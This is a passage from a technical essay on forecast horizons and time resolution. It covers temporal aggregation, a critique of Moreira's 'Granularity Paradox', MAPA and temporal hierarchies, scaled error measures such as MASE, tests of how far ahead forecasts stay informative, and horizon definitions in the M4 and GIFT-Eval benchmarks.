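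Germany's weather service ran into this problem with AICON, its machine-learned model with a 3-hour step. In *AICON*, Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026) describe a trial version trained on sequences of eight steps, or 24 hours. In June 2025, it beat the service's physics-based model on most upper-air measures in the northern hemisphere and the tropics. However, training on longer sequences had weakened features smaller than about 1,000 km. To keep them, Göcke and colleagues trained the operational model only on single 3-hour steps. It improves on the physics-based model for most surface variables in the first few days, but its surface-pressure forecasts are worse from about the second day.

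The operational version of GEM-3 takes 6-hour steps up to day 14, while the timing of weather within the day is still partly predictable, then 24-hour steps until day 126. This takes 168 runs, compared with 504 for 6-hour steps throughout. Levang and colleagues found that 6-hour steps remained generally stable beyond day 15 but that daily steps scored better. The daily steps don't show how the weather develops within each day, although the network still estimates the day's highest and lowest temperatures.

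## Choosing daily, monthly or yearly data

Business and economic forecasters, like the designers of GEM-3, have to choose a time step, which for them means deciding how finely to divide their records. A ministry that needs to forecast next year's total spending might have a dated record of every payment. It can forecast 365 daily values and add them up, forecast 12 monthly values and add those up, or total its past spending by year and forecast a single number. *Temporal aggregation* means turning a fine series into a coarser one, usually by summing or averaging.

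### What summing does to a series

Suppose a shop sells 10 units a day on average, and its daily sales vary independently around that average with a standard deviation of 5. High and low days partly cancel over longer periods, so the standard deviation is 50 percent of average sales for a day, 9 percent for a month and 2.6 percent for a year. Outliers also shrink relative to total sales, since a single order of 100 units is ten times an average day's sales but less than 3 percent of a year's.

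Yearly totals have no seasonality, since each contains every season once. Kourentzes, Rostami-Tabar and Barrow (2017), in *Demand forecasting by temporal aggregation*, show a monthly series with a strong seasonal pattern and one outlier. In quarterly totals the pattern is smoother and the outlier weaker. In yearly totals the seasonal pattern is gone, and a slight trend hidden in the finer data becomes visible.

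Aggregating monthly data into yearly data shrinks the sample, so thirteen years of records give 13 values instead of 156. Aggregation can also remove patterns that help with forecasting. In *Exploring the association between time series features and forecasting by temporal aggregation*, Rostami-Tabar and Mircetic (2023) measured 42 features of 48,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, a large public contest between forecasting methods. They then recalculated the features for totals over 2 to 12 months. Seasonality and the correlation between neighbouring values both weakened. By a standard measure of predictability, the noisiest series became easier to forecast and the others harder.

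### Errors in a total

If a forecaster predicts N values of average size m, and the errors are independent with standard deviation s, the error of the total has a standard deviation of s√N. The total itself is Nm, so the relative error is

s√N/(Nm) = s/(m√N)

It falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of values. The shop's figures follow this pattern if the forecast is always 10 units a day.

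A constant bias does not cancel when forecasts are summed. If every forecast is too high by b, the total of N forecasts is too high by Nb, and the relative error is b/m for any N. Overestimating the shop's daily sales by half a unit, or 5 percent, also overestimates the year's sales by 5 percent. This bias barely changes the daily RMSE, which rises from 5.00 to 5.02 units, but it raises the RMSE of the yearly total from 96 to 206 units.

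Correlated errors cancel less if the correlation is positive and more if it is negative. When errors k values apart have a correlation of ρₖ, the variance of the total's error is

s²[N + 2(N − 1)ρ₁ + 2(N − 2)ρ₂ + … + 2ρ_N₋₁]

If the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.5 and decays geometrically as the days get further apart, the shop's yearly error is 4.5 percent instead of 2.6 percent. With a correlation of −0.5 between neighbouring days, it is 1.5 percent.

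The square-root rule compares a short total with a longer one, such as a month with a year, so it is not a reason to prefer fine data. Dividing the same year more finely gives more values, but each is smaller and has a larger relative error. For the shop, 12 monthly errors of about 28 units produce the same yearly error, 96 units, as 365 daily errors of 5 units.

### Moreira's "Granularity Paradox"

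Moreira (2026) argues in *The Granularity Paradox* that finer data improve a model's fit to the past but worsen its forecast of a fixed period, because a recursive model then has to take more steps. The evidence is one series, the value of IT services contracts in Portugal's public procurement registry from 2012 to 2024. Ten models forecast it at six resolutions, from yearly to daily. The table gives the gap between the forecast and actual totals as a percentage of the actual total, averaged over eight test periods.

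| Model | Year | Quarter | Month | Two weeks | Week | Day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence (naive forecast) | 18 | 17 | 26 | 45 | 24 | 24 |
| Drift (naive plus average past change) | 16 | 17 | 31 | 49 | 23 | 23 |
| Rolling mean | 25 | 18 | 22 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Linear trend | 17 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| ARIMAX (ARIMA with an extra input) | 14 | 18 | 21 | 30 | 32 | 33 |
| SARIMAX (the same with seasonality) | – | 19 | 19 | 26 | 25 | 26 |
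| Holt-Winters (exponential smoothing) | 38 | 21 | 19 | 23 | 65 | 426 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 27 | 29 | 21 | 25 | 26 | 17 |
| LSTM (recurrent neural network) | 42 | 27 | 20 | 36 | 35 | 4 |
| N-BEATS (feed-forward neural network) | – | 20 | 16 | 11 | 12 | 11 |

The Holt-Winters results fit Moreira's argument best, with an error of 19 percent from monthly data and 426 percent from daily data. ARIMAX also gets steadily worse as the data become finer. The LSTM's error rises between monthly and two-weekly data, but with daily data it is the lowest in the table. Moreira's explanation is that 4,754 daily values are enough to train the LSTM, whereas at intermediate resolutions the number of steps grows faster than the benefit of the extra data.

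The results do not show that finer data generally increases forecast error. With daily instead of monthly data, the error was lower for five of the ten models, higher for four and almost the same for the linear trend.

### Is feedback the cause?

Moreira supports the argument with an AR(1) whose coefficient the forecaster overestimates by δ. Leaving out future shocks, the size of the error after h steps is the starting deviation from the mean times

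(φ + δ)ʰ − φʰ

If a coefficient φ below 1 is estimated as φ + δ, the forecast error after h steps is (φ + δ)^h − φ^h times the starting deviation. This error diverges only if the estimate exceeds 1, so Moreira's claim that it diverges exponentially over a daily forecast's 365 steps does not hold in general. When the estimate is below 1, both terms shrink towards zero. For example, if the true coefficient is 0.99 and the estimate is 0.995, the error is 0.5 percent of the starting deviation after one step, peaks at 25 percent near step 138 and falls to 13 percent by step 365. With an estimate of 1.005, it reaches six times the starting deviation by step 365.

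Even a bounded error of this kind can add up to a large error in a forecast total, because it has the same sign at every step. If the series starts 50 percent above its mean, the daily errors in the first example add up to about 10 percent of an average year's total. A monthly model can produce the same error. Over 30 days, daily coefficients of 0.99 and 0.995 become monthly ones of 0.74 and 0.86, so overestimating the monthly coefficient by 0.12 has the same effect on the total. The formula is a reason to avoid daily data only if δ is the same size at both intervals, but in the earlier AR(1) example, the standard error of the daily coefficient was about a thirtieth of that of the monthly one.

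The persistence results are also hard to attribute to feedback. Moreira classes persistence as a recursive model, but it repeats the last value, so its 365th forecast is identical to its first and nothing compounds. Its error still ranges from 17 to 45 percent because the resolution determines which value it repeats. For white noise around a mean, forecasting a yearly total as 12 times last month's figure gives a squared error 13 times the variance of a yearly total, because that month's noise enters the forecast 12 times with the same sign and so acts like a bias. Repeating last year's total gives a squared error of only twice that variance.

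Something similar may have happened to Holt-Winters. Moreira blames its seasonal estimates, which the model feeds back over 365 steps. But in its usual additive form, the method forecasts h steps ahead by adding h times the latest slope and a seasonal term to the latest level. The yearly total therefore includes any error in the slope 1 + 2 + … + 365 = 66,795 times. An error in the daily slope of 2.3 percent of an average day's spending is enough to make the total wrong by 426 percent. Exponential smoothing estimates the slope mainly from the latest values. With similar smoothing weights, these values span a few weeks in daily data but many months in monthly data, so passing fluctuations affect the daily slope much more.

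Moreira takes the stability of the linear trend, which has no feedback, as confirmation that feedback causes the paradox. But a straight line fitted to the same 13 years should give nearly the same total at any resolution.

Moreira also concludes that RMSE hides the failure of Holt-Winters, since its RMSE falls from 12.6 million with monthly data to 5.3 million with daily data. But monthly spending is much larger than daily spending. The monthly RMSE is about a third of an average month's spending, while the daily RMSE is more than four times an average day's, so the failure is clear when RMSE is compared with average spending.

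The warning about good fits to past data rests partly on daily persistence, which has an R² of 0.78 on the training data but misses the yearly total by 24 percent. (An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than predicting the mean.) The drift model should fit almost as well one day ahead, since it only adds the tiny average daily change to the persistence forecast. But its training R² is −0.18, which suggests that Moreira's training figures do not all measure the same thing.

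The LSTM's 4 percent comes from a single random seed, and Moreira cautions against relying on its exact size. Its R² of 0.66 on daily test values would be remarkable for forecasts up to a year ahead, since seven of the other models had a negative R² on the same values. Moreira tuned the neural networks and XGBoost on the first test period and kept those settings at every resolution, which may have favoured some resolutions. The table covers one series and eight test periods, which is too little data to establish which resolution is best in general.

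### Adding up forecasts or aggregating first

Aggregating data before forecasting can improve accuracy only when the model is imperfect, because a forecaster who knows the true model gains nothing by discarding the finer detail. Larger experiments have tested how often aggregation helps in practice.

Rostami-Tabar, Goltsos and Wang (2023), in *Forecasting for lead-time period by temporal aggregation*, compared three methods on more than 76,000 quarterly, monthly and daily M4 series. The first forecasts the original series and adds up the forecasts. The second totals past data in separate blocks as long as the period of interest, then forecasts the next total. The third does the same with overlapping blocks, so 36 months give 25 twelve-month totals instead of 3. For each method, software chose a model from the exponential smoothing or ARIMA family.

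Neither form of aggregation improved accuracy overall. Adding up forecasts was the most accurate of the three methods for about half of the series, and for up to three quarters in some groups of daily series. Its advantage grew as the totals covered longer periods. With exponential smoothing on monthly data, separate blocks gave an average error 1 to 12 percent higher than adding up forecasts for two-month totals and 13 to 51 percent higher for yearly ones, depending on whether the series had a trend or seasonality. Separate yearly blocks leave very few observations, which probably explains much of the difference.

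Rostami-Tabar and Mircetic found a similar result for yearly totals in the 48,000 monthly series. Adding up monthly forecasts was more accurate for 63 percent of the series, and converting the data to yearly totals before forecasting was more accurate for 37 percent. Adding up monthly forecasts tended to work better for series with strong trends or high correlation between neighbouring months. Noisy, nonlinear or strongly seasonal series were more likely to benefit from aggregating first.

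*To aggregate or not to aggregate* (Rostami-Tabar, Babai and Syntetos, 2023) shows the role of correlation most clearly. It derives the MSE of all three methods for demand that follows an ARMA process with one autoregressive and one moving-average term. The forecasts come from simple exponential smoothing, which moves the previous forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest value. Aggregating first lowered the MSE by up to 34 percent when autocorrelation was negative and by up to 13 percent when demand was uncorrelated. It always raised the MSE when autocorrelation was positive.

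These gains come from a weakness of exponential smoothing, which starts from the first observation and approaches the long-run average slowly. For uncorrelated demand, that average is the best forecast. A forecast of the yearly total that starts from a single month multiplies that month's noise by 12, so its variance is 144 times the monthly variance, compared with only 12 times when it starts from a yearly total. When demand is positively correlated, aggregation loses the information in the latest months, as in the earlier example of two-month totals.

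Rostami-Tabar and colleagues turn this into a rule:

- If the series has no significant autocorrelation, aggregate first.
- If the autocorrelation is positive at every lag examined, use the original data.
- Otherwise, aggregate with overlapping blocks.

The test of the rule used 5,092 long monthly series from M4. Almost all had strong positive autocorrelation, and forecasts from the original data had the lower MSE at every series length and for totals over 2, 7 and 12 months. The test therefore supports only the second part of the rule.

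Demand for slow-moving goods is an exception to the M4 results. A spare part may sell on only a few days a month, and most standard methods handle long runs of zeros badly. Kourentzes, Rostami-Tabar and Barrow report that several studies found gains from aggregating such series. One common rule is to add up sales over the delivery time plus the interval between stock reviews, which is the period the stock has to cover.

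### Combining forecasts from several resolutions

A forecaster can use several resolutions instead of choosing one. Rostami-Tabar, Goltsos and Wang found that a weighted average of their three methods helped, but a plain average did not. The weights depend on each method's past errors, and a method that has done worse than the combination so far gets no weight. When exponential smoothing was used to forecast yearly totals from monthly data, the weighted average had an error 13 to 16 percent lower than adding up monthly forecasts did. For two-month totals, the errors of the two approaches were within about 1 percent of each other.

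Part of the gain for yearly totals may be unrealistic. The test moved the forecast origin forward one month at a time, and the published algorithm updates the weights at each origin with the error from the previous one. For a yearly total, a forecaster would have to wait another eleven months to know that error.

The Multiple Aggregation Prediction Algorithm (MAPA) combines the parts of a forecast separately. Kourentzes, Petropoulos and Trapero (2013), in *Improving forecasting by estimating time series structural components across multiple frequencies*, describe three steps, which for a monthly series are:

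1. Average the series over blocks of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12 months, which gives 12 versions of it.
2. Fit an exponential smoothing model to each version, and split its forecast into a level, a trend and a seasonal part.
3. Convert all the parts back to monthly values, average each kind of part across the versions, and add the three averages together.

A yearly forecast has no seasonality, so averaging it with a monthly forecast would halve the seasonal swing. MAPA therefore takes the seasonal part only from the blocks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 months, which divide the year evenly and still show seasons. If the series shows no trend at one block length, that trend counts as zero in the average.

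Kourentzes, Petropoulos and Trapero tested MAPA on 2,829 series from the M3 competition and 1,483 half-yearly US economic series. The table compares its errors with those of ordinary exponential smoothing, using the geometric mean of the ratio between the two.

| Data | Near steps | Middle steps | Far steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly (1–2, 3–4, 5–6) | +15% | −3% | −3% |
| Half-yearly (1–3, 4–6, 7–8) | −5% | −12% | −12% |
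| Quarterly (1–3, 4–6, 7–8) | +26% | +5% | −5% |
| Monthly (1–6, 7–12, 13–18) | +7% | −4% | −5% |

MAPA did worse at the nearest steps in three of the four datasets and better at the farthest steps in all four. The paper's explanation is that coarse versions of a series reveal the slow movements that matter most at long range. Counting missing trends as zero may also contribute, because it flattens the average trend, and flatter trends often forecast better that far ahead. A simple average of MAPA and ordinary exponential smoothing did better than either alone on the quarterly and monthly data.

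*Temporal hierarchies* adjust forecasts made at different resolutions so that they agree. *Forecasting with Temporal Hierarchies* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2015) uses a monthly series to make 28 forecasts for the coming year: 12 for single months, 6 for two-month periods, 4 for quarters, 3 for four-month periods, 2 for half-years and 1 for the year. The method finds the 12 monthly values that, individually and when summed over the longer periods, come closest to the 28 forecasts, measured by weighted squared differences.

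In the simplest version, the weights are based on the assumption that a forecast's error variance is proportional to the number of months it covers. Suppose the forecasts are 50 and 60 for the two half-years and 120 for the whole year. With only these three forecasts, the method raises each half-year by 2.5, to 52.5 and 62.5, and lowers the year to 115, midway between 120 and the half-years' sum of 110. With all six resolutions, the adjusted yearly total is the unweighted average of the six yearly totals they imply.

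Athanasopoulos and colleagues applied this version to 1,428 monthly M3 series. The next table compares both this version and simple sums of monthly forecasts with separate forecasts made at each resolution. The horizon is one year for the yearly totals and 18 months for the other resolutions.

| Forecast target | Smoothing, added up | Smoothing, hierarchy | ARIMA, added up | ARIMA, hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
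| Year | −20% | −25% | −29% | −33% |
| Half-year | +1% | −5% | −3% | −10% |
| Quarter | +2% | −3% | −4% | −9% |
| Month | 0% | −4% | 0% | −3% |

The largest gains are for yearly totals, but most of that improvement comes simply from using monthly data. The hierarchy lowered the yearly error by a further 7 percent compared with adding up monthly forecasts, with either type of model.

The hierarchy also protects against a bad monthly model, as Athanasopoulos and colleagues showed with simulated monthly series based on Belgium's public deficit. When the monthly model had the right form and only its parameters were uncertain, adding up its forecasts lowered the RMSE of yearly totals by 3 to 10 percent compared with forecasting the totals directly. When they instead used exponential smoothing models that could not represent the monthly process, adding up the forecasts raised the RMSE by 69 percent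 with 12 years of data and a three-year horizon, and by 150 percent with 40 years of data and a ten-year horizon. The monthly models did not capture a steady drift that was easy to see in yearly data, and the resulting bias accumulated in the totals. In both cases, the hierarchy's RMSE for yearly totals stayed within 2 percent of the direct forecast's.

In a case study of 13 weekly series on demand for emergency departments in the UK, combining weekly to yearly forecasts in a hierarchy lowered the average error by 16 to 19 percent at horizons of 1, 4 and 13 weeks. Over the whole year, it lowered the error of the weekly forecasts by 5 percent and that of the yearly total by 43 percent. The 43 percent reduction is in large part because the separate yearly model used for comparison was fitted to only three complete years of data.

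## Scale-free error measures and the comparison of horizons

Forecasters who compare different series, or daily and yearly versions of one series, need an error measure without units, such as a percentage or a ratio. Such a measure can still depend on the horizon or the sampling interval, so equal scores at one month and at one year need not mean equally good forecasts.

### The common measures

Suppose a shop sold 100, 110, 105, 115 and 110 units in the past five months. It forecast 114 and 110 units for the next two months and then sold 120 and 100. The errors are 6 and −10 units, which gives an MAE of 8 and an RMSE of 8.25. The naive forecast was 110 for both months, with errors of 10 and −10, so its MAE and RMSE are both 10.

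| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) | Average of 100 × absolute error / observation | 7.5% |
| Symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) | Average of 200 × absolute error / (observation + forecast) | 7.3% |
| Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) | MAE / MAE of one-step naive forecasts in the past data | 1.07 |
| Root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) | RMSE / RMSE of one-step naive forecasts in the past data | 1.04 |
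| Relative MAE | MAE / MAE of the naive forecast for the same dates | 0.80 |
| Theil's U | RMSE / RMSE of the naive forecast for the same dates | 0.82 |
| Skill | 1 − MSE / MSE of the reference forecast | 32% |

The two scaled errors divide the forecast error by the size of past monthly changes. These changes were 10, −5, 10 and −5 units, with a mean absolute value of 7.5, so MASE is 8/7.5. For a seasonal series, forecasters usually replace the one-step change with the change since the same point in the previous season.

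MASE is above 1 here, although the forecast beat the naive forecast for the same two months, because MASE divides by the naive method's one-month-ahead errors from earlier months, when sales moved less. The relative MAE divides by the naive errors in the two forecast months, which were larger because sales moved more and the second forecast was made two months ahead.

### Where they fail

MAPE is undefined when an observation is zero and very large when one is close to zero. It also has no clear meaning on a scale without a natural zero. An error of 1 °C at 20 °C is 5 percent, but in Fahrenheit the same error is 2.6 percent. A sales forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100 percent, but there is no limit on the error of one that is too high, so choosing forecasts to minimise MAPE leads to low ones.

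Despite its name, sMAPE is not symmetric either. If the shop sells 100 units, a forecast of 90 scores 10.5 percent and a forecast of 110 scores 9.5 percent. If it sells nothing, every positive forecast scores 200 percent. sMAPE can be negative when observations or forecasts are negative.

Dividing each error by the naive forecast's error for the same date avoids percentages. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, proposed this ratio as the relative absolute error. It becomes huge whenever the naive forecast is almost right. Theil's U is less sensitive to such cases because it divides one average by another. Few forecasters outside economics used Theil's U, and Armstrong and Collopy cite a 1982 survey in which only 2 percent of 145 academics and practitioners preferred it.

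Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler introduced MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. They tried the existing measures on three series: one from the M3 competition, monthly returns on Disney shares, and sales of a lubricant in large containers. Zeros, negative values and repeated observations made many of the results infinite or undefined, and only MASE worked for all three. Hyndman and Koehler also note that individual relative errors have an undefined mean and infinite variance. Ratios of averages need several forecasts of the same series, so a forecaster cannot compute them from a single forecast at one horizon. MASE can score a single forecast because its denominator comes from past data and is zero only if those data never changed.

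Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, adds that MASE, unlike various other measures, has the properties required by the standard statistical tests of whether two methods are equally accurate.

Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, show that averaging MASE across series overrates the benchmark. If a method halves the benchmark's error on one series and doubles it on another, the average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which makes the benchmark look better. The average is also 1.25 if the two methods swap roles. They propose a weighted geometric mean of relative MAEs instead, which is 1 in this example with equal weights. However, one perfect forecast has a ratio of zero, which makes the whole geometric mean zero.

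Davydenko and Fildes also warn that series with a very small denominator can dominate an average of MASE values. A related problem arises when the volatility of a series changes. In Merton's share data, scaling errors from the early 1930s by changes from the mid-1960s would make them look about four times as large.

Scaling does not settle the choice between absolute and squared errors. For the spare part that sells ten units on one day in five, a daily forecast of zero has a MASE of 0.63, and a forecast of 2 units, the correct mean, has a MASE of 1.00. RMSSE reverses the order, with 0.79 for the zero forecast and 0.71 for the mean. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore recommend choosing an error measure to suit the characteristics of the data.

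### MASE at long horizons

The denominator of MASE normally measures one-step error, whatever the forecast horizon. When a random walk is forecast by its last value, the error grows with the square root of the horizon h, so MASE is √h. This is the best possible forecast, but its MASE exceeds 1 at every horizon beyond the first step.

MASE also depends on the sampling interval. Suppose the average absolute change in a random walk is 10 units over a month. It is then 34.6 units over a year and 1.81 units over a day. A naive forecast one year ahead has an average absolute error of 34.6 units at any of these sampling intervals. MASE divides this error by the average absolute change over one interval, which gives 3.5 on monthly data, 19.1 on daily data and 1 on yearly data.

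A one-year lag in the denominator removes this difference. The denominator is then the average change since the same date a year earlier, which is 34.6 units on both monthly and daily data, so MASE is 1 in both cases. Different horizons are still not comparable, because the naive forecast scores 0.29 one month ahead and 1.41 two years ahead. The longer lag also requires more than a year of past data, and in a growing series the denominator includes a year of growth.

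Hyndman and Koehler describe a MASE of 2 as an error about twice as large as the naive method's one-step errors in the past data. It does not measure how the naive forecast would have done at the same horizon, where its errors could be much larger.

A MASE below 1 does not prove skill either. Past values of white noise contain no information about future values, yet the long-run average has a MASE of 0.71 at every horizon, an error 29 percent smaller than the benchmark's. This is because the naive forecast also includes the noise in the last observation.

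### Comparing with a reference at the same horizon

One remedy is to divide the forecast's error by the error of a naive forecast at the same horizon. The ratio is then 1 at every horizon for a random walk, but it still changes with the horizon for a series that returns to its mean. The table uses the monthly AR(1) with φ = 0.9 and σ = 1 and assumes that the forecaster knows the true model.

| Months ahead | RMSE | MASE | Skill against the naive forecast | Skill against the long-run average |
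|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 5% | 81% |
| 3 | 1.57 | 1.5 | 14% | 53% |
| 6 | 1.94 | 1.9 | 23% | 28% |
| 12 | 2.20 | 2.1 | 36% | 8% |
| 48 | 2.29 | 2.2 | 50% | 0% |

As the horizon lengthens, the same forecasts appear to improve in one column of skill and worsen in the next. Skill against the naive forecast is (1 − φʰ)/2, which rises with the horizon because the naive forecast repeats a deviation that will have faded by the target date. At 48 months the best forecast is the long-run average, and its skill of 50 percent comes entirely from the weakness of the naive forecast.

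Skill against the long-run average is φ²ʰ for this process, and it is zero when the forecast contains no more information than the average. Breitung and Knüppel point out that this skill equals 1 − U² if the forecaster computes Theil's U with the average as the reference. It measures how much the forecaster still knows at each horizon, but only for a stationary series.

A random walk has no long-run average, and its sample variance grows with the length of the record. Over 600 months, the variance around the sample mean is typically about 100 times the variance of one monthly shock, while the naive forecast one year ahead has an MSE of 12 times that shock variance. The forecast's skill is therefore about 88 percent, although the changes are unpredictable. Breitung and Knüppel recommend applying their measure to the changes in such a series instead of its levels.

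When the records differ in resolution, forecasters can score every model on one common target, such as total sales for the year. They add up the daily forecasts and the monthly forecasts separately, then compare each total, and the yearly forecast, with actual sales. They divide all the errors by the same number, so the choice of scale cannot favour any resolution. This method leaves only one outcome a year and ignores when the sales took place, so a model that predicts the Christmas peak in July could still have zero error.

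An average error over the forecast path depends on how many points lie near the origin. Reporting the error at each step, labelled in clock time, avoids this. It can also reveal differences that an average would hide. In the monthly M3 forecasts, for example, MAPA's losses in the first six months and its gains after that nearly cancel over the full 18 months. The separate figures are less precise, though, because each uses only a fraction of the errors.

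### Testing how far ahead a forecast is informative

An uninformative forecast rarely has a measured skill of exactly zero, so a small positive value may be due to chance. To check for this, Breitung and Knüppel developed tests of the null hypothesis that the forecast's MSE at a given horizon is no smaller than the variance of the series. They test one step ahead, then two, and so on, until they can no longer reject the null hypothesis. The last horizon at which they reject it is the *maximum informative horizon*. They can stop there because the error of an optimal forecast of a stationary series cannot decrease as the horizon grows.

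The standard test of equal accuracy, by Diebold and Mariano, works badly for this purpose. An uninformative forecast is nearly the same as the average, so the two sets of errors are almost equal and their difference does not follow the usual distribution. Breitung and Knüppel simulated a series that was predictable one step ahead and no further. With 50 forecasts, the standard test detected the predictability in 12 percent of simulations, and their modified version in 71 percent.

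Their second test regresses the outcomes on the forecasts and checks whether the slope is significantly above zero. It detected the predictability in 61 percent of the simulations and gave fewer false alarms. In a second simulated series, also unpredictable beyond one step, the modified test wrongly detected predictability at two steps in 19 percent of cases and the slope test in 5 percent, the intended rate.

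The two tests also treat bias differently. Forecasts that are always 3 points too high may have a larger MSE than simply forecasting the average, even though they rise and fall with the outcomes. The slope test counts them as informative because a user could subtract the 3 points.

Breitung and Knüppel applied both tests to the average forecasts in a survey by the firm Consensus Economics. The data cover up to 79 quarters from 1996 to 2016 and horizons up to six quarters ahead. The table gives the median result across the euro area and seven large economies. For the interest rate, the median covers only seven of these eight. A horizon of zero is the current quarter.

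| Variable | MSE test (quarters) | Slope test (quarters) |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, growth on the previous quarter | 1.5 | 2 |
| Consumer prices, growth on a year earlier | 3 | 3 |
| Private consumption, growth on the previous quarter | 0.5 | 3 |
| Three-month interest rate, change in the quarter | 2 | 2 |

The result for consumer prices is less impressive than it looks. Year-on-year growth covers four quarters, and a forecaster looking two quarters ahead already knows the first and usually part of the second. That knowledge alone should keep the forecast informative for about three quarters. The two tests give very different results for consumption, perhaps because the forecasts are biased.

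The Federal Reserve's figures put the limit for growth at about five quarters partly because they measure growth over four quarters, whereas the figures above measure it over a single quarter. Breitung and Knüppel cite a similar contrast from Galbraith and Tkacz, who found that forecasts of GDP growth were informative for about one quarter when they measured growth from the previous quarter, and for about four when they measured it from a year earlier.

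Events known in advance can extend the horizon over which forecasts are informative. Breitung and Knüppel found that Japanese inflation forecasts were informative at all six quarterly horizons when the sample included large changes in sales tax, which governments announce well in advance. They shortened the sample to exclude these changes.

A test can also stop too early because the remaining information is too slight to detect. In another simulation, the series followed an AR(1) with φ = 0.42, an estimate for US output growth. Forecasts of such a series are in principle informative at every horizon, but their skill falls from 18 percent at one quarter to 0.5 percent at three. With 50 or 100 forecasts, the tests detected information at all four horizons tested in only 1 to 3 percent of the simulations, and the most common result was one quarter. The estimated maximum informative horizon therefore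 depends on the series, the number of forecasts and the quality of the forecasting method.

The average in these tests comes from the same period as the outcomes. In the version published in 2021, Breitung and Knüppel added a second class of tests that uses the average of the data available at each origin.

### Overlapping errors

One-year-ahead forecasts made in successive months are exposed to mostly the same future shocks. Breitung and Knüppel note that errors h steps ahead are typically correlated with the h − 1 errors before them. A test that assumes these errors are independent overstates the evidence.

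For a random walk with normal shocks, the size of the effect can be calculated from the proportion of shocks that the errors share. Twelve-month errors from origins k months apart share 12 − k of their 12 shocks, so their correlation is 1 − k/12, and the correlation between their squares is (1 − k/12)². Adding up the correlations between squares shows that ten years of monthly forecasts, 120 in all, estimate the MSE about as precisely as 15 independent forecasts would. Daily forecasts over the same ten years produce 3,650 errors, but the precision is still that of about 15 independent forecasts.

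Forecasters can handle overlapping forecast periods in two ways. They can use only forecasts whose periods do not overlap, which leaves ten in this example and discards some information. Or they can keep all the forecasts and estimate the correlation between the errors when calculating the uncertainty, as Breitung and Knüppel do. That estimate is imprecise when the horizon is long compared with the record, because it is based on the same few independent periods.

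### Horizons in the M3 and M4 competitions

The organisers of the M competitions set a number of steps for each sampling interval. In M4, held in 2018, these were as follows.

| Data | Steps to forecast | Clock time |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 6 | 6 years |
| Quarterly | 8 | 2 years |
| Monthly | 18 | 18 months |
| Weekly | 13 | 3 months |
| Daily | 14 | 2 weeks |
| Hourly | 48 | 2 days |

The hourly forecasts have eight times as many steps as the yearly ones but cover about a thousandth of the time. Comparing errors between these groups therefore cannot separate the effect of clock time from that of the number of steps, and the series also differ. The choice of scale also affects the comparison. If all the series were random walks, the naive forecast with one-step scaling would have a MASE of 2.4 at the last yearly step and 6.9 at the last hourly step. Scaling by the 24-hour lag instead would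 reduce the hourly figure to 1.4.

Averaging errors at each step can also mislead when the series have different sampling intervals. Hyndman and Koehler plotted the MASE of four methods at each forecast step, averaged across all M3 series. M3 forecasts covered 6 steps for yearly series, 8 for quarterly and 18 for monthly, so the average at step 6 combines errors at six years, eighteen months and six months, and averages at later steps exclude the yearly series.

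With percentage errors, this can make accuracy appear to improve. Suppose all the series are close to random walks with a typical error of 10 percent after one year, and each of the three groups has equal weight. At step 6 the typical errors are 24 percent for the yearly series, 12 for the quarterly and 7 for the monthly, an average of 14.6. At step 7 only the quarterly and monthly series remain, with typical errors of 13 and 8 percent, an average of 10.4. The average has fallen by more than a quarter, although the typical error has risen in both remaining groups.

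### GIFT-Eval

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for foundation models and other forecasting methods, with 23 datasets containing 144,246 series. It uses M4's horizons for the M4 data. For the other datasets, the short horizon depends on the sampling interval and subject, and the medium and long horizons are 10 and 15 times the short one. *One-Embedding-Fits-All* (2025) lists the ranges as 6 to 48 steps for short forecasts, 480 to 600 for medium and 720 to 900 for long.

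These labels describe the number of steps, not clock time. M4's yearly forecasts, which reach six years ahead, belong to the short group. The 900-step forecasts count as long, although they cover only two and a half hours because the data are recorded every ten seconds. An hourly forecast of 720 steps covers 30 days.

The next table gives the CRPS of several models divided by that of the seasonal naive forecast. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones now score better, but the results show how relative scores behave.

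| Model | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 1.20 | 2.08 | 2.11 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| PatchTST | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Moirai (large) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Chronos (base) | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| TimesFM | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The CRPS of PatchTST, a neural network trained separately on each dataset, improves relative to the seasonal naive forecast as the forecasts get longer. Its error may still rise, because a forecast can gain on a naive reference while both get worse, as in the AR(1) example. PatchTST's MAPE relative to the same reference worsens, from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.96. The two measures may disagree because CRPS scores the whole distribution, and the seasonal naive forecast's uncertainty estimates may be poor at long range.

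The short column also covers different data from the other two. Only 3,896 of the 144,246 series have medium and long forecasts. Aksu and colleagues found that the data with short horizons had stronger trends and more persistence, so a difference between the first two columns may come from the series rather than the horizon. The medium and long columns use the same series, so comparing them is fairer.

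Aksu and colleagues attribute the weaker results of TimesFM and Chronos beyond short horizons to recursive forecasting and accumulated error. Their table gives this explanation limited support. TimesFM's CRPS is 3 percent higher than PatchTST's on short forecasts and 57 percent higher on medium ones. On long forecasts, which have 1.5 times as many steps as medium ones, the gap narrows to 50 percent, whereas accumulating error would normally widen it. Moirai also goes from 4 percent better than PatchTST on short forecasts to 20 percent worse on medium ones, although it outputs all the steps at once. Some of the gap may arise because they trained PatchTST on each dataset, whereas the foundation models' training data overlapped with the benchmark partly or not at all.

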